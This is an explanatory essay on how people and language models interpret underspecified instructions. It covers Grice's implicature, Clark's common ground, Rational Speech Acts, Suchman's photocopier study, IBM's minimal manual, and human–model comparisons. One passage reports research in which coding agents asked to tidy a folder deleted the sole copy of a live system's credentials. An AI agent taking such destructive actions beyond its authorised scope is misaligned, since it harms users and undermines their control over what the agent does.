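# How language models and human readers interpret underspecified instructions and documentation

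## What instructions leave out and how readers fill the gaps

An underspecified instruction leaves open something its reader must settle to do what the writer wants. Most instructions are underspecified, even short, ordinary ones. Suppose one programmer sends another the message "delete the old branch". A branch is a separate line of work in a software project, where a programmer develops a change before merging it into the main line. The message leaves at least three things open. Several branches may have sat untouched for months, so the reader may not know which one is "the old branch". The branch may contain work that nobody merged, and the reader can't tell from the message whether losing that work would matter. The branch also probably exists on both the programmer's own machine and a shared server, and deleting one copy doesn't delete the other.

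A colleague asked to delete a branch will usually do it without asking which one, because the two people talked about the old login page that morning and there is a branch for it. Language models now get the same sort of message, and many can delete the branch themselves. Users often complain that models follow the literal words where a person would have seen what the writer meant. People also complain that models do things nobody asked for. Judging either complaint requires an account of how readers fill gaps, and philosophers and psychologists had worked out much of this before there were language models to instruct.

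### Ambiguity and missing information

An instruction is ambiguous when its words allow several reasonable readings, and incomplete when it omits a detail the reader needs. In a project with two stale branches, "delete the old branch" is ambiguous, though one more word would identify the branch. The instruction is also incomplete, because no reading of it reveals whether the unmerged work matters.

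Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, cross this distinction with a division of what an instruction has to supply. The goal is the result the writer wants. The context is whatever identifies the things to work on and how to get at them. The constraints are the limits: which actions the reader may take, whose approval they need, what they must preserve. For the branch, the combinations come out roughly like this:

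| | Ambiguous | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Sort out the old branch" (delete it, or merge it?) | "About the old branch" |
| Context | "Delete the old branch", where two are old | "Delete the branch", with no hint of which branch or project |
| Constraint | "Delete the old branch but keep anything important" | "Delete the old branch", where an unmentioned team rule protects unmerged work |

Researchers define "underspecification" differently. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks, uses the term only for missing information and treats ambiguity separately, while *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026), a study of question answering, counts ambiguous expressions as a type of underspecification. The broader definition is more useful here because an instruction like "delete the old branch" is ambiguous and also leaves out information.

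Missing information is harder to spot than ambiguity, though. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) points out that competing readings are visible in the request, whereas a missing fact leaves no trace, and a model can assume a value for it and answer confidently. The results of Huang and colleagues fit this. They tested agents, which are language models that act through tools such as commands and file edits, on full and degraded versions of 48 tasks. Across 20,160 runs, missing information lowered the success rate more than ambiguity did, whether the problem was in the goal, the context or the constraints.

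The effect depended on what the instruction left unclear. When the goal was unclear, the share of tasks the agents completed fell by 57.2 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask a question and the experiment was designed not to answer. When the constraints were unclear, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73 points. A user who checked only whether the task was done would have noticed almost no difference. The 73-point drop overstates the agents' failures, however, because the scoring held them to the original rules even where the researchers had removed a rule from the instruction, and no reader can reliably follow a rule they haven't been given.

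### Implicature and common ground

People rarely notice such gaps, and the classic explanation is that they assume the other person is being helpful. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) treated talk as a cooperative effort. Under his cooperative principle, participants should contribute what the accepted purpose of the exchange requires at that point. His more specific maxims are to give as much information as the purpose needs and no more, to say only what you believe and have evidence for, to be relevant, and to be clear. He noted that the same expectations hold where nobody is speaking. For example, someone who is mending a car and needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six.

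In one of Grice's examples, a man standing beside a car that won't move says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by hasn't said that the garage is open, but the remark would be irrelevant unless they thought it was open, or might be, and had petrol to sell, so the driver concludes that they think so. Grice called this an implicature, something a speaker conveys without saying it and the hearer works out by assuming the speaker is cooperative. The hearer relies on the ordinary meaning of the words, the context, background knowledge and the cooperative principle, and assumes that all of this is available to both of them. The speaker can cancel an implicature without contradiction, as in "There's a garage round the corner, but I think it's shut."

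Grice stated his maxims for the exchange of information but remarked that this was too narrow, since people also talk to direct what others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* gives the example "Could you close the door?", a question that people answer by closing the door. Instructions such as "Delete the old branch" also carry implicatures. The reader may infer that nothing on the branch matters, because a cooperative colleague who knew it held a month of unmerged work would have mentioned it. If the writer has forgotten about that work, the inference is reasonable but wrong.

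Implicature also depends on what the two people share, and sharing turns out to be stricter than it sounds. Clark (1996), in *Common Ground*, a chapter of his book *Using Language*, describes standing on a beach with his son, both looking at a conch shell. Each sees the shell, and each can see that the other sees it. The scene is a shared basis. Something is common ground for a group, on this definition, when three conditions hold:

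1. every member has information that some basis holds;
2. the basis shows every member that all the members have that information;
3. the basis indicates the thing in question.

For the branch, the basis might be the morning's conversation about the login page. The programmers need this shared basis even if each knows separately that the old login page is no longer used. Clark imagines that he and his son both believe he will be home at six. Clark believes it because of a note he left that his son never read, and his son believes it because of a different note that Clark never got. They happen to agree, but neither has good grounds for relying on the agreement.

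Some common ground comes from belonging to the same community. Two programmers can each assume the other knows what merging is. The rest comes from shared experience, which is usually how they know which branch is meant. People also misjudge their common ground. Clark might think he and his son had agreed that the shell was a snail's, and learn otherwise only when he mentions it later and the boy asks, "What snail shell?" That question begins a repair, which is the process of noticing and fixing a misunderstanding during the exchange.

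Instructions are so thin largely because gaps are easy to repair. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) argue that people aim only for understanding good enough for the purpose at hand and try to keep their combined effort low. It often takes less effort to offer a rough phrase and let the listener help than to compose a perfect one. They quote an expert telling a novice how to assemble a pump. The expert describes the spout, waits for an "Okay", and only then says where it goes.

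The efficiency depends on the medium. Two people talking face to face are in the same place, can see and hear each other, and receive each word as the other says it. In Clark and Brennan's comparison, email and letters have none of these advantages, but the reader can reread the message and the writer can revise it before sending. Someone who emails the instruction "delete the old branch" therefore can't see that the reader is puzzled. A manual presents a further problem, because its reader may have nobody to ask. An agent working alone on a written request is closer to the reader of the email than to the novice with the pump.

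### Putting numbers on the inference

Unlike Grice's account, the Rational Speech Acts model specifies how confident a reader should be in an interpretation. Goodman and Frank (2016), in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, present it as a listener who reasons about a speaker, who in turn reasons about a simpler listener.

Suppose a programmer reports that "some tests fail". Strictly speaking this is true even if every test fails. Most readers would nonetheless take it that some of them pass, and the model reconstructs how they get there. A literal listener weighs every state of the world in which the words are true, according to how probable each state was beforehand. The speaker picks words that would lead this literal listener to the right state, with some allowance for the effort of saying them. A pragmatic listener then hears the words and reasons back to the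 state that would best explain the speaker's choice. With *m* for a state and *u* for an utterance:

- Literal listener: L₀(*m* | *u*) ∝ P(*m*) if *u* is true in *m*, and 0 otherwise
- Speaker: S(*u* | *m*) ∝ exp(α × [ln L₀(*m* | *u*) − cost(*u*)])
- Pragmatic listener: L₁(*m* | *u*) ∝ S(*u* | *m*) × P(*m*)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so dividing by the total in each line makes the probabilities add up to 1. P(*m*) is the prior, the probability of the state before anyone speaks. The number α is the speaker's rationality. At 0 the speaker talks at random, and as α grows the speaker comes closer to always choosing the best available utterance.

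A simple example has two states, "some but not all fail" and "all fail", each with a prior of 1/2, and two utterances, "some" and "all". The costs are zero and α is 1, so the speaker chooses each utterance in proportion to the probability the literal listener would give to the true state.

A literal listener who hears "some" can rule nothing out and assigns each state a probability of 1/2. On hearing "all", the same listener is certain that all the tests fail. If some but not all of the tests fail, "all" would be false, so the speaker always says "some". If all of them fail, "some" scores 1/2 and "all" scores 1, so the speaker says "some" a third of the time and "all" two thirds of the time. A pragmatic listener who hears "some" weights each state by its prior probability times the chance that the speaker would say "some" in that state. The weight is 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 for "some but not all" and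 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 for "all". The pragmatic listener's probability that some tests pass is therefore 1/2 divided by 2/3, or 3/4, compared with 1/2 for the literal listener.

The result depends heavily on the model's settings. Raising α to 4, which represents a more careful speaker, changes the 3/4 to 17/18. If α is 1 but the reader starts out 90% sure that all the tests fail, perhaps after watching the server crash, "some tests fail" lowers that only to about 81%. *The Rational Speech Act Framework* (Degen, 2023) makes the same point about prior beliefs, using the example of someone known to finish every plate of cookies, but adds that in the preliminary evidence these beliefs shift people's reading of "some" less than the model predicts. "Some" also suggests "not all" more strongly in reply to "Did all of them fail?" than in reply to "Did any of them fail?"

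The same reasoning can identify which object a speaker means. Goodman and Frank describe three faces, one with a hat and glasses, one with glasses only and one with neither, and a speaker who can mention either a hat or glasses. People who hear "my friend has glasses" tend to choose the face with glasses only, since a speaker who meant the face with both would have mentioned the hat. A programmer faced with two stale branches, one of which has an obvious name, might likewise infer that "the old branch" is more likely the other, since the writer could have used the name. But the model is harder to apply here because it requires a list of alternative utterances, and there is no short list of what a colleague might have written in place of "delete the old branch".

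The literal listener is only a starting point for the calculation, and Degen says explicitly that using it doesn't imply such listeners exist. Real adults differ in how readily they go from "some" to "not all". In one experiment that Goodman and Frank recount, most five-year-olds accepted that "some of the horses jumped over the fence" when all three horses had jumped it. Yet even three-year-olds show signs of drawing this kind of inference in games like the one with the faces, where they can see the alternatives. One proposed explanation is that the five-year-olds could reason about speakers well enough but didn't think of "all" as something the speaker might have said.

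### How a language model comes to follow instructions

In pretraining, a developer trains a language model on an enormous body of text, repeatedly adjusting it to give a higher probability to whatever came next. At this stage, the model continues documents. Given "delete the old branch", it might produce a plausible reply, or three more messages in the same style. The developer then trains it on instructions paired with good responses, and after that on ratings of its answers. These ratings come from people, other models, or automatic checks such as running a program's tests, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

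This training sequence doesn't determine how literally the finished model will read instructions. The pretraining text is full of people relying on implicature and being understood. Ratings can favor either a literal reading, which takes the stated words as the whole of what the writer wants, or an intent-based reading, which takes them as evidence of what the writer wants and adds what the context supports. Raters reward the literal reading when they compare the answer with the exact wording of the request, and the intent-based reading when they judge whether the answer was useful. An automatic test rewards whatever passes it. Different models, and successive versions of the same model, are therefore likely to differ in how literally they read.

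In Clark's terms, such a model has a lot of communal common ground but little personal common ground. Its training covered what programmers generally know about branches, but not the conversation about the login page. Its only information about that conversation is whatever the prompt contains. The prompt is the text someone gives the model, including any standing instructions from a developer.

An agent can find some of the missing information by looking for it. The model proposes an action, software carries it out, and the result is added to the text the model reads before proposing the next action. This software, called the harness, also supplies the context and decides when the model must ask permission. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a setup for software and research tasks in which an agent can list, read and edit files, run the project,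 try experiments, ask the user questions, and submit its work. Each time the agent reads, it has a chance to fill a gap in its instructions before taking an action that may be impossible to undo. For example, an agent told to delete "the old branch" could list the branches with the date of the last change to each and check which of them hold unmerged work before deleting anything.

### Four responses and two errors

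When an instruction leaves something out, a person or a model can take the words literally, guess, look for evidence, or ask. A programmer told to delete something stored both on their own machine and on a server might take "delete" in its narrowest sense and remove only the local copy. They might instead remove both copies, because people usually want both gone, or check the project's history or written rules first. They could also ask the user. Huang and colleagues define a clarification request as an explicit question to the user or controller about information or permission the task needs, so an agent double-checking its own output does not count. Asking takes the user's time, so it is worthwhile only when a wrong guess would do more harm than the interruption.

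Coding agents can find some missing requirements by looking through the project instead of asking the user. Liu and colleagues examined 100 recorded sessions in which people worked with coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added in later messages, 52% could have been inferred from the project itself. An agent could not have found the rest there, however carefully it read.

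Readers can mistakenly do less than the writer meant or more than the writer authorised. Literal execution, in Liu and colleagues' sense of never going beyond the stated requirements, tends to lead to the first error. For example, a reader might delete the local branch but leave the copy on the server, where somebody could download it again next week. The second error occurred when Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave four coding agents a casual request to tidy a folder of five files. Two were rubbish, two belonged to the project, and one, named .env.old, was the only copy of the passwords and keys for a live system. Three of the four agents deleted it.

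Wording made a large difference to this second error. Qu and colleagues ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they stated what the agent was allowed to touch. The agent overstepped in 17.1% of runs without that statement and in none with it. The harness mattered at least as much. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs depending on the harness, and the low rates came from the harness that stops to ask before continuing.

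Literal readers can do too much, just as free readers can. A programmer who deletes a branch, following the message exactly, may destroy a month of unmerged work that nobody meant to give up. The outcome alone therefore does not reveal which kind of reading produced it. An agent that deletes the passwords in .env.old may have guessed liberally at what "tidy" covers, or it may have taken the word "old" in the file's name literally.

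The popular claim that models read instructions literally and people do not is harder to establish than it seems, because everyday evidence often compares a colleague who has years of shared history with a model that has only a four-word instruction. Adults also vary in how literally they read, five-year-olds accept "some" where "all" is true, and agents that empty folders are going beyond the literal text. A fair test would give the person and the model the same words, the same files and the same chance to ask questions, and would count both overly literal readings and unwarranted assumptions as mistakes.

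## People using a photocopier and a word-processor manual

In the 1980s it was easy to find people working alone from a manual. Offices were buying copiers and word processors that came with long instructions, and most of the staff who had to use them weren't technicians.

Users of a large Xerox photocopier called it "too complicated". This puzzled the designers, since even an elaborate photocopier is a fairly simple machine. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at the company's research centre in Palo Alto, spent about 20 hours in offices watching newcomers work the copier from written instructions. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, a thesis that became a book in 1987, Suchman (1985) reports that the newcomers were visibly confused and that she was no less confused herself.

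One early response at Xerox was to write more detailed instructions. Duguid (2013) recalls in *On rereading* that these often threatened to overwhelm people, and that someone reportedly proposed a second set of instructions to explain the first.

### Why explanation has no natural end

The sociologist Harold Garfinkel had already given his students instructions like that second set. In *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967), he describes asking them to write down an ordinary conversation, with what the people said on the left of the page and what they understood each other to be talking about on the right. One student recorded a talk with his wife. He told her that their four-year-old, Dana, had managed to put a penny in a parking meter without being picked up, and she asked whether he had taken Dana to the record store.

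On paper, her question seems unconnected to what came before, so the right-hand column explains it. Since Dana had reached a meter, her husband must have parked somewhere while the boy was with him. She knew he had stopped at the record store, either on the way to the nursery school or on the way back, and she wanted to know which. The couple already shared some of this knowledge, but they also let vague remarks pass and waited for later ones to clarify them.

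The students filled in the left column with little trouble. The right column became harder as Garfinkel pressed for accuracy, because each explanation they wrote had gaps of its own. When he told them to assume he would know only what they had literally written, they gave up and said the task was impossible.

People don't usually want everyday remarks spelled out. Garfinkel had 23 students insist that friends and acquaintances explain commonplace remarks, and they reported 25 such encounters. A woman who mentioned having had a flat tire was asked what she meant, and answered with open hostility that "a flat tire is a flat tire". A man who had called out "How are you?" went red in the face when the student asked whether he meant health, money or school work. Garfinkel picked these excerpts as typical, and the questions were silly. The excerpts show that people resent having to explain what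 any competent listener would know. Asking which of two branches to delete is different, because the speaker can see why the question needs an answer.

Suchman took from Garfinkel the idea that no writer can make instructions complete, because the reader always has to connect the description to the actual objects in front of them. She compares instructions to a shopping list, which specifies what to buy but not which aisles to walk down or how to choose between two brands. A longer list would still leave gaps, so a writer has to decide which ones are worth filling.

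### What readers need to know first

Often the most useful addition to a text is a few words about its overall subject. In *Contextual Prerequisites for Understanding*, John Bransford and Marcia Johnson (1972) played people a passage of short, ordinary sentences about washing clothes that never mentions clothes or washing. As reprinted in Psychology Rocks' *Bransford and Johnson (1972)*, it begins, "The procedure is actually quite simple. First you arrange things into different groups." Some listeners learned the topic before they heard the passage, some afterwards, and some never. They then rated how well they had understood it and wrote down what they could remember.

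| | Rated understanding (out of 7) | Ideas recalled (out of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| No topic | 2.29 | 2.82 |
| Topic given afterwards | 2.12 | 2.65 |
| Topic given first | 4.50 | 5.83 |

Listeners who learned the topic afterwards did no better than those who never learned it, even though they had heard the same words as the listeners who were told the topic first.

That experiment measured understanding and memory, but participants didn't do the washing. Peter Dixon's experiments come closer to testing how people use instructions. In one set, published in 1987, people followed written directions for drawing simple pictures out of geometric shapes. They read the directions faster when the first sentence said what the picture would be than when the component shapes came first. In an earlier set, from 1982, Dixon varied the order inside single sentences about operating a device. People read a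 sentence faster when the action came before the condition for taking it ("turn the knob when the meter reads 20") than when the condition came first. Dixon proposed that readers build a plan as they read and need an action to connect the other details to.

Readers who aren't told the topic of a text often supply one, and may not realise they have done so. *Cultural Schemata and Reading Comprehension* recounts a study in which students read passages with two possible meanings. One passage could describe either a wrestling match or a prison break, and another either an evening of cards or a woodwind rehearsal. Physical education students usually chose wrestling and cards, while music students usually chose the prison break and the rehearsal. Most reported being unaware of any alternative while reading, although more people noticed one in later repetitions of the study. Readers who see only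 one meaning won't ask for clarification, so if they have the wrong one, something outside the text has to alert them.

### The help system on the copier

Xerox then tried having a computer supply the instructions at the right moment. It attached what it called an expert help system to the copier, with a video display that presented one step at a time. The user first answered questions about the job, such as whether the original was bound, how many copies they wanted, and whether to print on both sides. The system used the answers to select a plan, a fixed series of steps with a condition attached to each.

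The program then worked backwards from the last step. If that step was incomplete, the program checked which of its conditions were unmet, went back to the step that would satisfy an unmet condition, and displayed the instructions for that step. One pair of users discovered that their page was too large, went back to ask for a reduction, and started the job again. The book was already on the glass under a closed cover, so the program skipped those steps and displayed the instruction to press Start. It had no record of what the users had done earlier and could not detect the book, but it could detect the closed cover, which was enough to produce the right instruction in this case.

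Suchman videotaped people using the system for the first time. She chose tasks that she had seen give newcomers trouble and left the users alone. She encouraged but didn't require them to work in pairs, because two people sharing a job that either could do alone keep telling each other what they think is happening. The tapes therefore recorded their reasoning while they were still confused, before they could revise it for an interviewer.

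She charted each tape in four columns. The first held what the users said and did that the machine could not detect, and the second held the few actions that changed something its sensors could register. The third held what the machine then displayed, and the fourth held the designer's reason for displaying it. Only the contents of the two middle columns passed between user and machine.

### One misunderstanding, step by step

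One pair of users wanted two-sided copies of a book. The copier could make two-sided copies only from loose pages, so they first had to copy the book page by page. To do that, they had to lift the hinged unit on top of the machine, lay the book on the glass, and slide a separate "document cover" over it. The table condenses Suchman's chart of what happened.

| Undetected by the machine | Detected by the machine | Display that followed | Designer's reason |
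|---|---|---|---|
| They find the latch | Top unit open | Place the original on the glass and slide the document cover left | The glass is now free for a book |
| One of them tugs at a feeder belt, then points to the whole top unit and asks if that is the cover | Top unit closed | Pull the latch and raise the top unit | Copying a book requires an open unit |
| They reread the steps, find they have done them all, decide the machine will carry on by itself, and wait | Nothing | No change | Nothing new to respond to |
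| They wonder why they must open it again and conclude that the book is lying wrongly on the glass | Top unit open | Place the original and slide the document cover left | As in the first row |
| One of them notices the word "slide" and finds another cover inside | Document cover closed | Press Start | All conditions met |

Every display was correct by the program's rules, but the pair mistook another part for the document cover. The on-screen instructions covered how to close it and why it was there (to shield the user's eyes from the light), but not which part it was. The pair then came up with two sensible theories to explain the repeated instruction. The second would have required a machine that could detect how a book was lying on the glass, which this one couldn't.

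Suchman traces these theories to habits from conversation. The users took a new instruction as a sign that their last action had been right, and silence as a sign that they hadn't finished. They took a repeated instruction as a request either to repeat the action or to do it properly. These rules work with a human helper, who would mention going back a step because the user had undone something, but they fail with a program that goes back without comment. Another pair made the same mistake and took the old instruction for a new one. One of them objected that they had already passed the step, saying "I just banged it down", but they carried on.

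A person standing beside the machine would have pointed to the right cover within seconds. Suchman cites a study by Julie Burke in which instructors explained how to assemble a toy water pump face to face, by telephone, on audio tape or in writing. Face to face, they began with very short descriptions and watched what the learner did. On the phone, they listened for the learner's replies. With no contact, they tended to over-describe, apparently trying to prevent every possible problem. The chance to respond mattered more than speech. This partly explains why manuals are so long and why the length helps less than their writers hope.

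### When nothing appears to be wrong

Unlike the pair with the cover, two other users did not realize that anything was wrong. They wanted four copies of a loose document of several pages, and the instruction on the screen was to put all their originals in the document handler. They put in only the first page, as they would have done on an older copier, and there is no sign on the tape that they read the instruction. Designers often complain that people ignore instructions, and Suchman suspects this happens because people think they already know how to proceed.

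The machine's sensors registered paper in the handler but could not detect that pages were missing, so it made four copies of page one. "So it made four of the first?" one user asked, and nothing on the display contradicted her. When they replaced page one with page two, the machine detected paper where there should have been none and instructed them to remove the original. The user read this as a description of what she had just done. She said she had moved the original and put in the second page, which left the users and the machine each waiting for the other to act.

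Users could also mistake correct operation for a failure. One pair asked for five copies and got one, because the machine was first making the loose master from which it would later print the five. They looked for a remedy on the display, which showed only the next step. Later they waited eleven seconds for the other four copies to come out.

People correct themselves while following instructions, but they have only the evidence they get, and they often misread it. Suchman repeats a story from a school science lesson with two identical pans of water. After one child failed with the first pan and another succeeded with the second, the class decided the second pan was lucky and began to queue for it.

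Her study doesn't show how often these problems occur, because she chose difficult tasks, selected the stretches of tape where things went wrong, and gives no count of users who had no trouble. The tapes do show how a misunderstanding can persist through a whole series of accurate instructions. The practical lesson for documentation writers is to describe what the reader should see after a step as well as the step itself. "The machine will now copy every page in the tray" would probably have been enough to help the pair who ended up with four copies of page one.

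### A manual for people who skip

John Carroll and his colleagues at IBM based a manual on much the same lesson. They had watched office workers learning to use word processors from the manufacturers' training books, which led the reader through drills in a fixed order. The learners skipped sections that seemed irrelevant, started procedures that the book had only previewed, and tried things based on hints they noticed on the screen. One flipped through the pages and said, "This is just information." Carroll called such people active users and thought manuals should suit them, since nobody had managed to change how they learned.

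Carroll, Smith-Kerker and colleagues (1987), in *The Minimal Manual*, cut the standard training book for IBM's Displaywriter to 45 pages, less than a quarter of its length. They removed the welcome chapter, the previews and reviews, the index and the troubleshooting appendix. Readers typed their first document after seven pages, compared with page 70 in the standard book. The writers also deliberately left out some details, such as which disk drive to use, because this was shown on the screen and they wanted people to look there. Elsewhere they included questions such as "Can you find this prompt on the screen?" Readers who couldn't find it knew immediately that something had gone wrong, the sort of check the copier's users lacked.

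Most of what the writers added was help with mistakes. For example, learners often pressed the Cancel key without holding down the Code key, which had a different effect. They could undo this by pressing Cancel again while holding down Code. The new manual covered this mistake wherever it was likely to come up.

Testing the drafts on about 20 learners exposed a problem with the order of one sentence. It told readers to turn the system off but to be sure to remove all diskettes first, with the warning in capitals. Learners appeared to be carrying out the sentence as they read it, so they had switched the machine off before they reached the warning. The writers moved the warning to the front. Dixon found that people read a sentence faster when the action comes first, but a sentence that is quick to read can still be dangerous if the reader acts halfway through it. Instructions should therefore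 put any step that has to happen first ahead of the action.

The manual could also be too brief. Learners couldn't see why a document needed a name before it existed, so the writers added almost half a page about this. They had hoped that people would work out for themselves how to revise a document, but had to give up on that as well.

### What the shorter manual changed

In the first experiment, 19 people, most of them professional secretaries or typists, spent up to three days in a mock office learning the system from one manual or the other. They had ringing phones, memos to type and a hotline to call. The ten with the minimal manual spent 40% less time learning, averaging 5.1 hours on the basic topics and 4.9 on the advanced ones, and completed 2.7 times as many parts of the test tasks. That last figure somewhat overstates the minimal manual's advantage, because several people with the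 standard manual ran out of time before the advanced tasks. On the basic tasks alone, the advantage was 50%. The minimal group also got through the advanced material faster, even though much of it came from a second book that both groups used.

In the second experiment, 32 people worked for a single day with an observer beside them. Half had three hours to study with the manual and then two hours for the tasks. The others started the tasks immediately and had all five hours for them.

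| | Minimal, study first | Minimal, tasks at once | Standard, study first | Standard, tasks at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes to start the system | 4.9 | 8.7 | 16.5 | 8.9 |
| Minutes to print a first document | 42.7 | 56.3 | 72.6 | 53.8 |
| Parts of tasks completed | 11.4 | 13.6 | 4.8 | 11.0 |

Overall, people with the minimal manual completed 58% more. The columns also suggest that people did worst with the standard manual when they studied it first, as its writers intended. Those who started the tasks right away did nearly as well with it as with the minimal manual. This is only a hint, because each group had only eight people, and the gap between the manuals in task parts completed did not differ to a statistically significant degree between those who studied first and those who started right away.

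Learners in the two groups made 6,885 errors, about 215 per person, and spent almost half their time recovering from them. Those with the minimal manual made 20% fewer errors and spent 10% less time on recovery, but neither difference was statistically reliable. They did make reliably fewer of the three common errors that the manual had singled out, including the Cancel mistake, and more often found what they wanted when they looked something up again. The open-ended exercises, meant to appeal to people who like exploring, were less successful. Most learners tried the first four, but very few tried the rest.

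The manual changed so many things at once that these experiments can't show which of them mattered. *What kind of minimal instruction manual is the most effective*, a follow-up by Black, Carroll and McGuigan, separated some of them. It compared four versions: a bare one with only the essentials, one with added practice, a longer one with extra explanation, and one that made readers infer some of the essential information. People learned best from the last version. This is good evidence that a gap can help readers if they can find the answer. The gap about the disk drive was of that kind, since anyone could fill it by looking at the screen. The name "document cover" left a worse gap, because it could have referred to several parts of the copier.

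Carroll and colleagues tested their own manual on office workers learning one word processor, and they say the result may not apply to other subjects. The result also concerns reading to learn, which Redish, in *Reading to Learn to Do*, distinguishes from reading to do, where a busy person wants to finish a job and may never need the instructions again. The two goals can call for different reading habits. Duggan and Payne found that people who read three or four steps before carrying them out were later better at the procedure without help than people who read and acted one step at a time. Someone who needs to do the job only once gains less from reading ahead, and will notice a mistake sooner by checking after each step.

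## The same task description given to a person and to a language model

A fair comparison of human and model readers has to give both the same words. In *How Humans Communicate Programming Tasks in Natural Language*, Pickering, Williams and colleagues (2025) had ordinary people describe small computing tasks to strangers, who tried to do them. Several language models then tried the same tasks from the same descriptions.

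The sender describes the task, and the receiver has to act on the description. For Study 1, the researchers recruited 242 people from an online work platform, about 30% of whom could program. They showed each sender a task inside a rambling story. In one story, a babysitter has to share bags of taffy between twins who throw tantrums if the split is uneven, and the underlying task is to count the even numbers in a list. Senders had to rewrite the task more simply and without the story. For example, "sort a list of milk brands" would become "sort a list of words".

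The sender and receiver then separately answered the same four test cases, the sender working from the original story and the receiver from the sender's version. Each case gave an input, such as a list of numbers, and asked for the output. Two cases were ordinary and two were edge cases, with unusual inputs such as an empty list. Each pair did this for four of the study's twelve tasks.

The researchers varied two things between pairs. Some senders saw five worked examples and were supposed to add their own to the description, while others saw none. Some receivers could reject a description, say what was unclear and chat with the sender, while others had only the text.

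Afterwards the researchers gave the final descriptions to six models, using the same prompt that the human receivers had seen. They also had each model write a short program from each description, and ran the programs on the test cases. All six models date from 2023.

### How often each receiver was right

| Receiver in Study 1 | Test cases right, answering directly | Test cases right, through a program |
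|---|---|---|
| People | 52% | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 59.8% | 45.6% |
| Code Llama, larger | 40.9% | 34.4% |
| Code Llama, smaller | 33.4% | 32.8% |
| Llama 2 chat, larger | 27.4% | 26.8% |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 27.1% | 38.3% |
| Llama 2 chat, smaller | 18.7% | 12.0% |

In Pickering and colleagues' comparison of people with models, GPT-4 scored about eight points higher than the human receivers, who read the same descriptions and got 52%. Pickering and colleagues give the receivers' score as 58.9%, almost level with GPT-4, but that is the average for all participants, including the senders, who read the original stories and got 66%. GPT-4's training may have helped it, since half the tasks came from a public benchmark for coding models. The other five models did worse than people.

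In a random sample of 100 descriptions, the researchers found that 45 contained all the information a receiver needed and 33 contained none of it. Almost a third described a related but different task. GPT-4 averaged 3.24 correct answers out of four on the complete descriptions and 1.85 on those with none of the necessary information. Lucky guesses explain part of the 1.85, because several tasks had only two possible answers.

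Who wrote the description can matter too. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a GPT model described made-up flags, then 15 people and four models each tried to pick the right flag from ten. People chose correctly 85% of the time from five-word descriptions and 43% from single words, close to the models' averages of 80% and 47%. The GPT model beat the people in both conditions when reading its own descriptions.

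### A description that lost the bus

One of the stories in Study 1 was about catching a bus whose driver accepts only exact change. "Small" is the number of one-dollar bills you have, "Big" is the number of five-dollar bills, and "Goal" is the fare. The receiver should report T if you can pay the fare exactly and F if you can't. One sender told the receiver to report T "if you have the exact amount needed".

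A receiver could reasonably take that to mean that all the money must add up to the fare. That reading gives the following answers to the study's four test cases:

| $1 bills | $5 bills | Fare | Correct answer | Answer if all the money must equal the fare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | $9 | F | F (total $8) |
| 6 | 1 | $4 | T | F (total $11) |
| 2 | 2 | $8 | F | F (total $12) |
| 5 | 4 | $10 | T | F (total $25) |

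The receiver gets two answers right and two wrong. The sender had left out the bus because the study asked for a general description. The bus looked like an unnecessary detail, but it made clear what "exact" meant, since anyone picturing a bus fare would know that you can pay with four of your six dollar bills and keep the rest. The mistake is easy to make. Pickering and colleagues make it in their one-line summary of the task, where they say the ones and fives must add up to Goal.

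Another sender asked whether "you can provide an amount exactly equal to Goal", which is closer to the right idea. But the sender never mentioned that Small and Big were numbers of one-dollar and five-dollar bills, so the receiver could only guess.

A familiar phrase can also mislead. In a story about a yodelling contest, anyone who enters twice is disqualified, so the list 9, 5, 3, 5 becomes 9, 3. Programmers usually take "remove duplicates" to mean keeping one copy of each item, which would give 9, 5, 3 and fail all four test cases. People and models both struggled with this task. A writer who uses a common phrase in an uncommon sense should add an example, since even a careful reader has no reason to suspect the unusual meaning.

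### What examples did

Examples most clearly helped the senders. Senders who saw examples got an average of 0.6 more of the four test cases right per task. Their receivers got only about 0.25 more right, which could have been chance. A third of the senders who were supposed to write examples didn't write any, perhaps because good examples are hard to think of.

Study 2 made examples harder to skip by requiring senders to enter them in a separate box. Its 95 participants described five more realistic tasks, such as working out a bill with special offers, and GPT-4 was the only receiver. The examples condition raised GPT-4's score by 0.42 of the four test cases when it wrote a program but made no difference when it answered directly. Wrong examples were associated with lower scores, and half of the non-programmers' descriptions contained at least one. Examples are therefore worth checking as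 carefully as the instruction itself.

Models can be better than people at learning from correct examples. In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) gave people and models the same sentences to label X or Y. "The duck is in the canyon" might get an X because it mentions an animal or because it mentions an outdoor place. When the instruction named the feature that mattered, people were almost perfect and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 came close. When the instruction didn't name the feature, and it had to be worked out from up to twenty labelled sentences, text-davinci-003 and its predecessor did better than people. Similarly large models that weren't trained on human feedback were much worse at following the instruction, so the ability didn't come from size alone.

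### Why questions helped so little

Pickering and colleagues expected receivers to do better if they could ask questions. In Study 1, being able to ask made a negligible difference, although 47 of the 64 pairs with a chat window used it. The researchers suspect that receivers mostly asked when the description was already bad. A sender who has misunderstood the task can't explain it, and senders got a third of their own test cases wrong.

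Questions about inputs and outputs led to something useful 61.5% of the time, compared with 48.1% for questions about what a quantity or term meant. For example, one receiver asked whether "even" applied to the whole number or to its digits. Complaints that the description was confusing were less productive, as was a question about whether there was enough wood glue, which came from a story about building a door.

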